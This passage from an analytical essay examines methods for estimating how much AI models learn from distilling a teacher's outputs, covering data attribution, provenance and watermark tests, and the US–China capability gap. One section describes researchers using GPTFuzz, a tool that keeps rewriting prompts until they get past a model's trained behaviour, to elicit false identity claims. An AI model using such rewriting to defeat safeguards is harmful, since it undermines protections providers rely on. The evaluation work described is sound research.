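Here δ is the predicted shift from removing the whole group, and *H*_f is the matrix of second derivatives of the behaviour. The extra term sums over pairs of examples and is large when many of them shift the model in the same direction. In six tests on small models, from logistic regression to an image classifier, the corrected estimates matched the effects of removing groups substantially better than the ordinary ones.

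When used to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, the correction beat the other selection methods on five of seven tasks. Ordinary influence scores did worse there than random selection because the top-scoring examples were too alike. The result is useful to developers, but it tests how to choose data rather than how well the estimates predict the effect of removing training data.

The correction doesn't fix every case, because Heo and colleagues still estimate δ by adding up the individual shifts. In the example with nine training examples, the behaviour is the skill *s* itself, which has no curvature, so the extra term is zero and the prediction doesn't improve.

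Length is another difficulty. Olmo 3 Think's fine-tuning examples average about 9,000 tokens, and only a small fraction of a trace could be teaching something useful. Yu and colleagues' dilution problem might then be worse than in their experiments, where the answer was always a single token. They point out that their tests don't cover long outputs. Attribution methods could also credit a teacher for the layout of its traces, which tends to be recognisable, as well as for the mathematics. When Schoenegger and Roth looked at which mathematics and coding examples different methods treated as similar, they often found a shared way of breaking down a problem or a shared style of prompt.

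Many developers follow distillation with reinforcement learning. Besides the problem of replayed attempts, this adds more training steps after distillation, and later training steps made Deng and colleagues' predictions less accurate. None of their four settings involved reinforcement learning. An investigator can instead apply attribution to the copy of the student saved just before reinforcement learning. But a teacher's contribution to that copy can have the opposite sign from its contribution to the finished model, as it did in the Qwen3-8B experiment described earlier.

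### Which models and questions the evidence supports

The evidence gets weaker as the question moves from single examples to whole teachers:

| Question | Largest language model in these tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What would leaving one example out of one step do? | Llama 3.2-1B | Rank correlation of 0.28 to 0.67 |
| Which documents taught an invented fact? | Qwen3.5-4B | Poor when many documents state it, much better after the repair |
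| What would deleting the top 2.5% of examples do? | OLMo2-7B | No reliable advantage over random deletion |
| What would the student lose without one teacher's data? | None | Unknown |

There is very little evidence for models with more than 8 billion parameters. Apart from Grosse and colleagues' work, the main result comes from Ruis and others (2025), cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, who applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. In only 30% to 55% of cases did the 500 highest-scoring documents include one that supported the fact in question. This result measures retrieval, so it does not show whether the scores would predict the effect of retraining.

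For a model the size of Olmo 3 Think, attribution is best used to decide what to investigate. It can help researchers choose which of a teacher's examples to read, or which teacher to leave out first when the budget covers only one retraining run. If it assigns teacher A three times as much influence as teacher B, that is a reason to test the ranking by retraining a small student once without A and once without B, but not enough to report that A contributed three times as many benchmark points.

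## Inferring a teacher's contribution from the student's behaviour

Most people who want to know how much DeepSeek or Moonshot owes to an American model can't see either company's training data. They can prompt the student model and read its replies, and if the developer has released the parameters, they can also compute the probability that the student gives to each token. Researchers have built provenance tests that use this evidence to judge whether a developer trained a student on a given teacher's outputs. Many of these tests produce a score, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the teacher contributed a lot.

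### Similar answers and mistaken identity

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Quantification for Large Language Models*, tried to measure the degree of distillation with two tests that need only text. In the similarity test, they gave GPT-4o and eleven other models the same prompts on general reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. A language model then scored, from 1 to 5, how closely each reply resembled GPT-4o's in style, logical structure and content. The average scores ranged from 3.63 for Llama 3.1 70B to 4.17 for Qwen-Max, with DeepSeek-V3 at 4.10. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24.

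These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how a model that never saw GPT-4o's outputs would score, and Lee and colleagues had no such model. Two good solutions to a mathematics problem look alike whoever wrote them. On the mathematics prompts, Phi-4 and two Qwen models resembled GPT-4o more closely than an earlier version of GPT-4o did.

The identity test measures how often a model claims to be another company's model. Lee and colleagues started with 50 prompts asking each model who made it, and used GPTFuzz, a tool that keeps rewriting prompts until they get past a model's trained behaviour. The strict score is the fraction of attempts in which the model wrongly claimed to be GPT or Claude. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious replies, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao gave almost none.

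| Model | Strict score, base model | Strict score, after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that base models are more distilled than instruction-trained ones. But developers add much of their distilled data after the base stage, so a score that tracked deliberate distillation should rise with instruction training, whereas this score falls sharply. More likely, the base models were trained on a lot of chatbot text from the web, as Lee and colleagues suggest, and instruction training then taught them their own names. Llama 3.1 70B has the highest score of the base models, yet its instruction-trained version resembled GPT-4o the least.

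A developer can also remove the evidence. Lee and colleagues say Phi-4 relies mainly on distilling GPT, yet it didn't have the highest identity score. It usually said that Microsoft had developed it, and they believe Microsoft wrote training data to teach it that. The Olmo team got a similar effect by deleting examples that named other developers. Some models also hallucinate, as Llama, Gemini and GPT all did when Lee and colleagues asked who developed "PersonGPT", an invented name.

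The fact that a model calls itself Claude is therefore weak evidence that it was distilled from Claude. Matching wording is stronger evidence. Some of Qwen-Max's replies under attack used the exact expressions Claude 3.5 Sonnet used, and about a third of its strict failures involved Claude. But a model can learn how another refuses requests without getting better at mathematics.

### Recurring sentence patterns

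Grammar is harder to clean out of the data than a name. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, introduce SCOUT, which compares a student's grammatical habits with those of several candidate teachers. It needs only text from each model:

1. Send the same prompts, usually 200, to the student and to every candidate.
2. Replace each word with its part of speech and count every run of three to five tags. Llama 3.3's "## Step 2" and Qwen3's "let me" both leave recognisable runs.
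3. Average each candidate's counts into a profile, and drop the 15% of patterns that vary least between candidates.
4. Measure the distance from each of the student's replies to each profile.
5. Correct the distances, because some candidates write in a way that is close to everybody's.
6. Choose the closest candidate, or abstain if the runner-up is nearly as close.

The corrected score for student *S* and candidate *T* over *N* prompts is

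*Z*(*S*, *T*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [δᵢ(*S*, *T*) − μᵢ(*T*)] / σ(*T*)

Here δᵢ is the distance on prompt *i*, μᵢ(*T*) is the other candidates' average distance from *T* on that prompt, and σ(*T*) is the spread of those distances. A very negative score means the student writes much more like *T* than the other candidates do.

Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models that other groups had built from two of DeepSeek's R1-distilled students, mostly by reinforcement learning. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve on two sets of mathematics prompts and two of conversation prompts, but not as the teacher of the two base models they all descend from. The signature can therefore survive much later training. In a separate test on small, newly distilled students, SCOUT identified the teacher for 18 of 19 mathematics students and 15 of 19 conversation students. The abstention rule also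 worked well in this test, as SCOUT didn't accept a wrong teacher for any student when the true one was removed from the list.

An investigator who has an earlier version of the student can use a different test. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, score each candidate by how much more probable its text is under the student than under the earlier version:

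score = average log-probability under the student − average log-probability under the earlier version

The subtraction matters because some models write text that any model finds easy to predict. Rawat and colleagues trained 24 small students on known teachers and kept the 19 that improved. When their test used the student's probabilities without the subtraction, it never identified GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-8B as the true teacher, but with the subtraction it identified the teacher every time. When they applied the test to QwQ-32B, the best match was DeepSeek R1, so some of what Olmo 3 learned from QwQ may have originally come from R1.

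This test needs token probabilities and the right earlier version of the student as a reference. When Jang and colleagues used a reference that had already been trained on R1's outputs, the test detected R1's influence in only 3 of the 12 descendants on mathematics prompts. With the correct reference, it detected that influence in all 12 on mathematics prompts, but in none on one set of conversation prompts and in 4 on the other.

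SCOUT is less accurate when the candidate teachers are closely related. With ten candidates on the list, it correctly chose R1 as the teacher of seven R1-derived models. After Jang and colleagues added the other six R1-derived models to each list, it chose R1 for only one of the seven, while Rawat and colleagues' test still got six right. An outsider with only text may be able to tell that the teacher was R1 or a model trained on R1, but not which one.

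SCOUT also tends to identify only the most recent teacher. Jang and colleagues took students of one teacher and trained them on 800 responses from another. After 40 responses, SCOUT identified the new teacher in 16 of 36 cases, and after 200 it did so in all 36. In a similar experiment, they removed the new teacher from the list of candidates at the end of training, and SCOUT identified the original one in 6 of 18 cases, no better than guessing. The first teacher might still account for much of what such a student can do. Jang and colleagues didn't train students on the second teacher alone, so we can't tell from their results how much of the first teacher's benefit remained.

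The size of SCOUT's margin doesn't measure the amount of teaching either. In small students each trained on about 1,000 responses, the average uncorrected margin was 0.26 with Llama 3.3 as the teacher, 0.14 with Qwen3 and 0.06 with GPT-OSS, perhaps because some teachers have more distinctive habits than others. On one set of mathematics prompts, at least five of the twelve R1 descendants moved closer to R1 during later training that included no new R1 text.

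### Watermarks that pass into the student

A provider can watermark its model's outputs before anyone trains on them. The watermark uses a secret key and the last few tokens to influence which of the plausible next tokens the model picks. Readers don't notice this bias, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the favoured tokens, which appear more often than they would by chance. Sander and others showed in 2024 that a student trained on watermarked text inherits a faint version of the bias, an effect they called radioactivity.

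*TextSeal* (2026) applies this to reasoning traces. The student models improved by 10 to 15% on GSM8K, and the watermark did not significantly change that gain. A provider can therefore watermark its outputs without making them less useful to paying customers, but the watermark does not make them less useful for distillation either.

Counting favoured tokens works badly if the developer collected the teacher's text at a low temperature, because the teacher then nearly always picks its most likely token and the watermark rarely changes the choice. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how a small separate model, the probe, would have to change to make the suspect's text more likely. It does the same for teacher text marked with the real key and for teacher text marked with each of 999 decoy keys. After removing the directions of change that ordinary models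 have in common, it ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely each one's direction of change matches the suspect's. If the suspect never learned from the marked text, the real key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

Chang and colleagues distilled 1,200 students with between 135 million and 8.2 billion parameters. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their test detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. Sander's token-counting test detected 29% and 1% in the same two cases. Later reinforcement learning did not remove the watermark. After further supervised fine-tuning on other reasoning data, Chang's test detected only 3% of students, even at a looser false-positive rate of 5%. A test with access to the student's parameters and the original training traces still detected 92%.

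The strength of a watermark is not a reliable measure of a teacher's share of the training data. In one comparison, Chang and colleagues trained every student entirely on traces from the same teacher and varied the fraction that carried the watermark. Their test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the traces were marked, and detected more than 90% of students when 75% were. Detection also depended on the rank of the update, a setting that controls how flexibly fine-tuning can change the student. On fully marked data, raising the rank increased detection from 16% to 100%.

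Watermarks won't settle the older disputes. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026 mark their text. The exchanges that Anthropic counted up to July came from earlier models, so they probably carry no such mark. Android Authority quotes Anthropic as saying that its key can show only how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text, and that detection works poorly on short samples. Android Authority also reports that the mark is weaker in factual passages. Only someone with the key can run the test, so an outsider must rely on the provider, which may also be the accuser.

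Two related methods also depend on the provider. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a teacher model only scores the student's attempts and writes nothing for it to copy, but the scores still leave traces in the form of the student's answers and its choice of solution strategy. A provider can use these traces to detect grading. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) describes an audit for a provider that has found the suspect's queries in its logs. The auditor gives the teacher the same prompts, tests the suspect against the teacher's reasoning, and reports whether there is evidence of distillation, with a p-value. A very small p-value means the auditor can be confident that distillation took place, but it doesn't measure how much the student gained from it.

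### Tracing individual sentences

*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the teacher's contribution more directly because it compares the student before and after distillation. The method requires token probabilities from three models: the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. In practice, this limits it to open models and rules out a teacher such as Claude.

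The distilled student first answers test questions. Liu and colleagues used the 2024 AIME, with 16 answers per question, and the science test GPQA Diamond, with 8. They split the answers into sentences, ran each answer back through all three models, and recorded how probable each model found every sentence given the text before it. The models may divide words into different tokens, so the comparison uses whole sentences. The probability of a sentence with *n* tokens is the geometric mean

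*p* = exp[(1/*n*) Σₖ log *p*ₖ]

where *p*ₖ is the probability of token *k*. A three-token sentence with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43, so one surprising word lowers the figure a lot.

Liu and colleagues then apply four rules in order:

1. If all three probabilities are within 0.1 of each other, the sentence is **shared**.
2. If the teacher's probability exceeds the original student's by more than a threshold β, it is a **teacher** sentence.
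3. If the original student's exceeds the teacher's by more than β, it is a **student** sentence.
4. Otherwise it is **boosted**: the teacher and the original student roughly agree, but distillation has changed the probability, usually upwards.

With β = 0.15 and invented probabilities, the rules work like this:

| Teacher | Original student | Distilled student | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | Shared |
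| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.85 | Teacher |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.75 | Student |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.85 | Boosted |

The 0.1 cutoff comes from ten people who looked at plots of the probabilities and marked the differences that seemed negligible. Liu and colleagues choose a β between 0.1 and 0.2 for each model and test, to separate the labels as cleanly as possible. The shares depend on this choice. For example, a sentence with a probability of 0.60 under the teacher and 0.47 under the original student is a teacher sentence when β is 0.1, but can become a boosted one when β is 0.15. Liu and colleagues report that the differences between correct and incorrect answers stay much the same across values of β.

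They applied the method to 7B and 8B students that DeepSeek had distilled from versions of R1, and to LIMO-v2, a 32B model that other researchers had trained on only 800 examples. On average, more than 70% of sentences at a given position were teacher or boosted sentences. Teacher sentences were especially common near the start of an answer, where the student analyses the question and makes a plan, and generally more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones. In LIMO-v2, boosted sentences were also more common in correct answers, at least in the later parts. In the two smaller students they were more common in incorrect answers, so distillation evidently strengthens some of a student's bad behaviours as well as its good ones.

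The labels can be misleading in long outputs. After about 4,000 tokens, nearly everything the 7B student wrote was labelled a teacher sentence, but its original version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, can handle only about 4,000 tokens. Beyond that point, the original model probably assigns low probability to any sensible sentence, so a sentence can get the teacher label even if many other models would have taught it equally well. The student may well have learned to write past 4,000 tokens from R1, but the label doesn't show that only R1 could have taught it.

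Liu and colleagues checked for this kind of error by taking a student they had trained on R1's outputs and repeating the analysis as if its teacher had been GPT-OSS-120B. Teacher sentences became the least common type, and the share of student sentences was relatively high. So the teacher label reflects more than the difference between a strong model and a weak one. But GPT-OSS was an easy case, because its clipped style ("Need third", in one of Jang and colleagues' examples) is unlike R1's. A model closer to R1, such as QwQ-32B, would have been a harder test.

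LIMO-v2 learned from both R1 and QwQ-32B, in unknown proportions. Liu and colleagues analysed its answers twice, once with each as the teacher. At each of the first 400 sentence positions, they subtracted the share of teacher sentences in incorrect answers from the share in correct ones, and then added up the differences:

| Test | R1 as teacher | QwQ-32B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9.41 | 7.66 |
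| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 7.09 | 7.88 |

Liu and colleagues tentatively suggest that R1's reasoning was particularly useful for science, which fits with R1 scoring much higher than QwQ on GPQA and about the same on AIME. But the totals make the differences look larger than they are. Dividing by 400 gives 2.4 and 1.9 percentage points per sentence for science, and 1.8 and 2.0 for mathematics. Liu and colleagues don't give error bars for these figures. The totals also can't be turned into shares of LIMO-v2's ability, because the same sentence can count as a teacher sentence in both analyses.

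Another problem is that correct and incorrect answers tend to come from different questions. If an easy question invites the kind of planning that R1 favours, teacher sentences will be more common in correct answers even if they don't help. Liu and colleagues have some better evidence that teacher sentences do help. When they trained new students on the teacher response with the most teacher sentences for each question, average scores were 1.7 to 2.5 points higher than when they chose responses at random. This method also favours long responses, so length may explain part of the gain.

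Even a perfect set of labels for the student's sentences wouldn't measure the teacher's contribution. If 40% of the sentences came from the teacher, the student without that teacher would have written others in their place, and some of those would have led to the right answer. Boosted sentences, which the student could already produce but the teacher's data made more likely, are even harder to credit to the teacher, because reinforcement learning might have strengthened them just as well.

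### From resemblance to debt

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and others tested whether a student that sounds like its teacher is also as capable. They trained fairly small open models on ChatGPT's replies. Human raters judged the results competitive with ChatGPT, but the students had learned its style rather than its accuracy. More targeted tests found that the students had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that their training data didn't cover heavily.

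That study describes the imitation models of its time. Students that learn from long reasoning traces now gain real skill, as DeepSeek's experiments with R1 showed. But a student can still inherit a teacher's traits without learning much else. Llama Guard 3 1B, one of the architectures Chang and colleagues used, scored only 3.8% on GSM8K after distillation, yet their test detected 56% of the students built on it at the strictest threshold. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 88.6%, and the test detected 74% of the students built on it. The five students that Rawat and colleagues set aside had also trained on a teacher's outputs without improving. A provenance test ought to flag such students, even though the teacher contributed nothing to their scores.

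A student can also acquire a teacher's skill without its style. In Wang's experiment, a student did better with Claude Fable 5's answers and reasoning rewritten in the style of Qwen than with Fable 5's own reasoning. A test for Fable 5's phrasing would probably have detected less of it in the better student.

Known students can be easy to tell from their teachers, too. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise models from the layout, grammar, word choice and meaning of their text. The classifiers identified which of eight model families had written a reply 81% of the time, and 56% of the time after the researchers had paraphrased the replies and stripped out formatting and punctuation. Guessing would score 12.5%. The classifiers also distinguished three distilled students from their own teachers with 75%, 78% and 99.6%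 accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was lower for most pairs of ordinary Llama models, between 61% and 72%.

This result doesn't contradict SCOUT's, because a student can be easy to distinguish from its teacher and still resemble it more than it resembles any other model. An obvious difference in style therefore doesn't prove that a student is independent of a suspected teacher. The classifiers' accuracy also depended on the task. They identified the family for 85% of explanations but only 36% of rewritten passages, because rewriting leaves a model little freedom. Modarres and colleagues also gave the classifiers a fixed list of possible models, and in a real case such a list may not include the student's teacher.

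Two models can resemble each other because they read the same web pages, including pages written by chatbots. Comparing the student with an earlier version, as Rawat and colleagues do, controls for any earlier resemblance but not for what the student learned from the web between the two versions. The comparison also can't distinguish a teacher from another model that learned from it.

### Which methods bear on amount

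Lee and colleagues' scores, SCOUT and the watermark tests are evidence about whether a student learned from a teacher, or from something close to it, but their results can't be converted into benchmark points. An outsider could try to calibrate them by training students on mixtures with 10%, 25% and 50% of a teacher's text and recording both the signal's strength and the gain in ability. But the signal also depends on the teacher's style, the fine-tuning settings and any later training, most of which an outsider doesn't know for a closed model. Two students with equally strong signals could therefore have gained very different amounts of ability from the teacher.

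Liu and colleagues' method gives more direct evidence of how much the teacher contributed, because it measures how the distilled student differs from the original and relates that difference to correct answers. It is best used to form a hypothesis, such as that R1 helped LIMO-v2 more in science than in mathematics. An investigator could then test the hypothesis by retraining the model without R1's examples.

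Provenance tests can also help an investigator choose which of the teacher's data to leave out first when retraining the student. Chang and colleagues tested 100 students that had learned mathematics from a watermarked teacher. With the most easily detected watermark and a 1% false-positive rate, they detected the mark in all 100 students using the same kind of mathematics prompts as in training, but in only one using ordinary chat. An investigator who finds a mark in a student's mathematics has good reason to start by retraining without the teacher's mathematics data. But the simpler problems in GSM8K exposed the mark in only 14 of the 100 students, so failing to find a mark on one set of questions doesn't mean that the teacher contributed nothing there.

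## Estimating how far a developer would have got without the teacher

A retraining experiment removes the teacher's data and keeps the rest of the training recipe fixed, but a company that lost access to the teacher would look for other data, move people and chips to other work, and perhaps release its model later. The company-level counterfactual is the model it would have had by a given date after making those changes. Nobody can rerun the company's history, so estimates have to rely on comparisons with other developers, trends over time, and guesses about what the company would have done instead.

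### How a company would adapt

A developer without the teacher would usually adapt, and so lose less capability than a simple ablation suggests. The easiest substitute is another model. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines pretrained its model Inkling independently, then used synthetic data from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 to start its supervised fine-tuning. An ablation without the Kimi data might show a large drop, but Thinking Machines could presumably have used Qwen or DeepSeek instead.

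Substitution works less well if every company loses the teacher at once. A single Chinese company cut off from Claude could still learn from other Chinese companies' open models. If all of them lost Claude, and the US agencies are right that several of those models learned from it, the substitutes would get worse too. The loss to the whole industry could then exceed the sum of what each company would lose if it alone were cut off.

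A developer can also replace a teacher with computing power. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba's Qwen3 report, in which distillation brought a small model to 74.4% on the 2024 AIME in 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning. That is ten times the price, but the extra 16,000 GPU-hours are only about 1% of what the Olmo team spent on training its first 32B Think model. For a company that can afford them, much of the loss becomes a bill instead of a lower score. (The ratio may not carry over to a competitor's API, because this kind of distillation uses the teacher's probabilities.)

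Human experts can also substitute for the teacher, though China may be short of companies that supply them. The blog Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects) reports from a visit to Chinese laboratories that the country has no real counterpart to Scale or Surge, the American firms that pay professionals to write and label training data. One team tried local vendors but gave up because their work was poor. Interconnected argues that such an industry would be easy to build if developers needed it, and so predicts that losing access to the teacher would set them back only temporarily.

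The same post argues that independent companies such as Moonshot depend on distillation more than laboratories inside large technology companies, which have their own customers' data. Part of its evidence was that Anthropic hadn't accused any of those laboratories. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, with a count more than six times Moonshot's. Alibaba may still depend on Claude less than Moonshot does, but the absence of accusations is no longer a reason to think so.

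The company would also have lost more without the teacher than an ablation suggests. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write, analyse and refine its internal software. If Claude helped MiniMax's engineers build a better training system, the student's training data would contain no record of that help, and retraining the student without Claude's text would not remove the benefit.

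That benefit could be substantial. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026) describes an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thinks the main cause is probably Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but is quite uncertain about this. A Chinese company that uses Claude through proxies would gain less than Anthropic, but even a fraction of that speed-up might matter more than a few million training examples.

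Whether to count this help depends on the question. Stopping only distillation would not affect it, while a complete loss of access to the teacher would end both. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list the two separately among the things Chinese developers get from the United States, alongside smuggled chips, purchased reinforcement-learning environments, espionage and returning researchers. They single out distillation because it may matter a lot and is relatively fixable.

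Losing the teacher can also leave a developer with fewer chips for experiments. Lambert describes in Interconnects how a company can use an API to make up for a shortage of chips. Without the teacher, that company would have to generate its synthetic data on its own chips. A retraining experiment that supplies the substitute data ready-made doesn't account for the chips needed to generate it.

### Testing the arguments about Chinese progress

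The US agencies infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese development. The scale is good evidence that the companies valued the outputs, since they paid for them and took some trouble to hide it. But it doesn't show how much they would have lost without the outputs, because that depends on the next best alternative. A company will buy a great deal from its cheapest supplier even if the second cheapest is nearly as good.

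The agencies also state that distillation significantly shortens development and reduces its cost, but do not estimate either effect. They say that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it distilled. If so, the figure understates what the model cost to create. The size of the understatement depends on what DeepSeek distilled and what the same data would have cost from another source.

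China's foreign ministry calls the accusations "groundless", according to *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In the Reuters story that AsiaOne carried, the two people who disputed the US official's view credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design as well as distillation. Osmonbekov quotes an example from Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum. A model's attention layers need more computation as text gets longer, and Burke says Chinese laboratories found algorithms that cut the complexity of the calculation roughly tenfold.

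A developer would keep the advantage of cheaper attention if it lost its teacher. That doesn't show that distillation was minor, because the two may reinforce each other. Cheaper attention lets a developer train on more long reasoning traces with the same chips. Distillation could also be both the "main reason" for China's progress and "one factor among several", if it is the largest of five. The two sides would have a measurable disagreement only if they said how large a loss they expect without distillation.

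Lambert comes closer to doing so. In February 2026, before Anthropic published its larger counts, he wrote that he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training, though he expects it to bring large gains in particular skills. His main reason is that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which most of the computing goes into the student's own attempts, and he thinks Chinese laboratories are excellent at it.

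This is a strong argument that distillation can't replace the developer's own work, but a weaker one that the teacher contributes little. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning nearly erased the benefit of earlier distillation for three Qwen models but more than doubled it for Gemma. If a base model already solves some of the problems, its developer can train it on its own successes, as DeepSeek did in its first experiment with V3-Base. On long agentic tasks, where a weaker model may almost never succeed, a teacher's demonstrations could be much harder to replace. The campaigns that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax mainly targeted those tasks.

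Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) attempts a number. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and the essay asks whether distillation could make up for a disadvantage of that size. It draws on three pieces of evidence:

- DeepSeek's R1-distilled students reached scores on MATH that would otherwise have taken orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. On GPQA, the saving was only severalfold.
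- Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so the essay treats sixfold as an upper bound.
- Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini model plausibly has several times fewer parameters. On some benchmarks it is much worse.

From these three examples, the essay tentatively concludes that distillation lets developers get several times as much from the same computing across a broad range of skills, which narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. The examples measure different savings (in computing, tokens and parameters), and none compares distillation with the developer's next-best plan, so the figure is more likely to overstate the loss from missing training data. It also excludes the loss of the teacher as a research assistant.

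### Reading the gap between American and Chinese models

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale using more than 50 benchmarks. It estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so that the two together best predict the scores. SCSP used the index in October 2026 to compare the best American and Chinese models:

| Date | American lead (index points, approximate) |
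|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 |
| January 2025 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 9 |
| Mid-2026 (Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3) | 5 |

SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation", because benchmarks can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation. The dates give some reason to doubt that distillation explains the convergence. The 26-point gap had shrunk by 23 points by January 2025, and the agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the catching up came before the period for which they describe industrial-scale distillation. Other models' outputs could still have helped, because Chinese developers may have distilled earlier without being caught, and ChatGPT's answers were widespread on the web.

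After shrinking earlier, the lead tripled to 9 points over the next ten months, while the alleged campaigns were under way. Distillation should narrow the lead, but the lead also depends on how fast the American companies improve, so the trend is compatible with either a large or a small effect. Without distillation, the lead might have reached 15 points.

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* instead bases its argument on how steady the gap has been. Since early 2025, the best Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones by a few months. The institute thinks this fits a cycle in which Chinese developers distill a new American model and then release their own better than it fits independent innovation. Such a cycle would produce a steady lag, but so would other ways of following American developers. Epoch AI points out that several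 laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months from limited public information. Epoch AI's essay attributes the steady gap to a steady gap in computing power. Just Security, which puts the average lag since 2023 at about seven months, also attributes part of it to the American advantage in computing.

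The newest case doesn't fit a cycle of several months very well. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, but Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 came out. Data collected in that time could have improved the last stages of K3's training, but most of the model must already have existed.

Even the size of the lag depends on the index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) estimated that K3 was about 1.5 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, which heavily weights agentic and short coding tasks, and 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. Chinese developers have also improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since about autumn 2025. scaling01 considers distillation as a possible cause, along with following being easier than leading, training aimed at well-known tests, and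 the luck of having picked the two fastest-growing Chinese companies.

### A model without a competitor's outputs

A more direct approach is to look for a developer that trained a model without a teacher. In June 2026 Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that it says it trained from scratch with "zero distillation" from other laboratories (Suleyman, 2026, *Building a hill-climbing machine*). According to the technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026), the model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Pretraining used 30 trillion tokens and about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, and mid-training used another 3.55 trillion tokens. Microsoft AI left out synthetic text and tried to remove AI-written pages from its web data. Reinforcement learning then started from a model with no deliberate training on reasoning traces.

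MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, 94.5% on the 2026 AIME, 87.7% on LiveCodeBench and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software engineering tasks. It scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 2025 AIME and close to the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. Sonnet was mostly a few points ahead on general knowledge, long documents and tool use. Human raters who compared answers to 1,276 everyday tasks preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet by 49% to 45%, but preferred Opus to MAI-Thinking-1 by 52% to 43%. Opus 4.6 was already available in February.

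Other models still had some influence on this one. Microsoft AI used a small Qwen model to find near-duplicate documents, and used language models to judge quality and decide which parts of some web pages to keep. These models helped select the training text, though they wrote none of it. By 2026 the web also contained many reasoning traces, and filtering probably didn't catch them all. Still, this is about as close as anyone has come to training a model at this level without a teacher, and it's strong evidence that a competitor's outputs aren't necessary to reach that level.

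Microsoft AI's success without distillation is much weaker evidence that a teacher's outputs don't help. The company didn't train an otherwise identical model with distillation, so we can't tell whether that model would have scored higher or been ready six months earlier. Microsoft AI concedes in its report that distilled abilities are "faster to acquire", but argues that they make a poorer base for long reinforcement learning. One success also doesn't show how often this approach fails, since a company that tried it and fell short would have little reason to publish a long report.

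Microsoft is also very rich, though the final training run isn't the main reason this matters. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at six times the active parameters times the tokens:

6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

*MAI-1*, a page of technical notes on the model, calculates that this run took about 3.76 million GPU-hours. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a leading Chinese company could probably do a run of this size.

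The experiments before the final run are harder for a developer with fewer chips to match. To compare two mixtures of training data for an earlier generation, Microsoft AI trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens each. By the same rule, that comparison took 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as many as pretraining the final model. The test was useful because the mixture that looked better for science at small scale turned out worse at large scale. Microsoft AI also trained several thousand smaller models to choose its data. A company with a tenth of the chips can't run experiments on this scale, so a teacher's ready-made data might help it more than it would have helped Microsoft.

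### When the student beats the teacher

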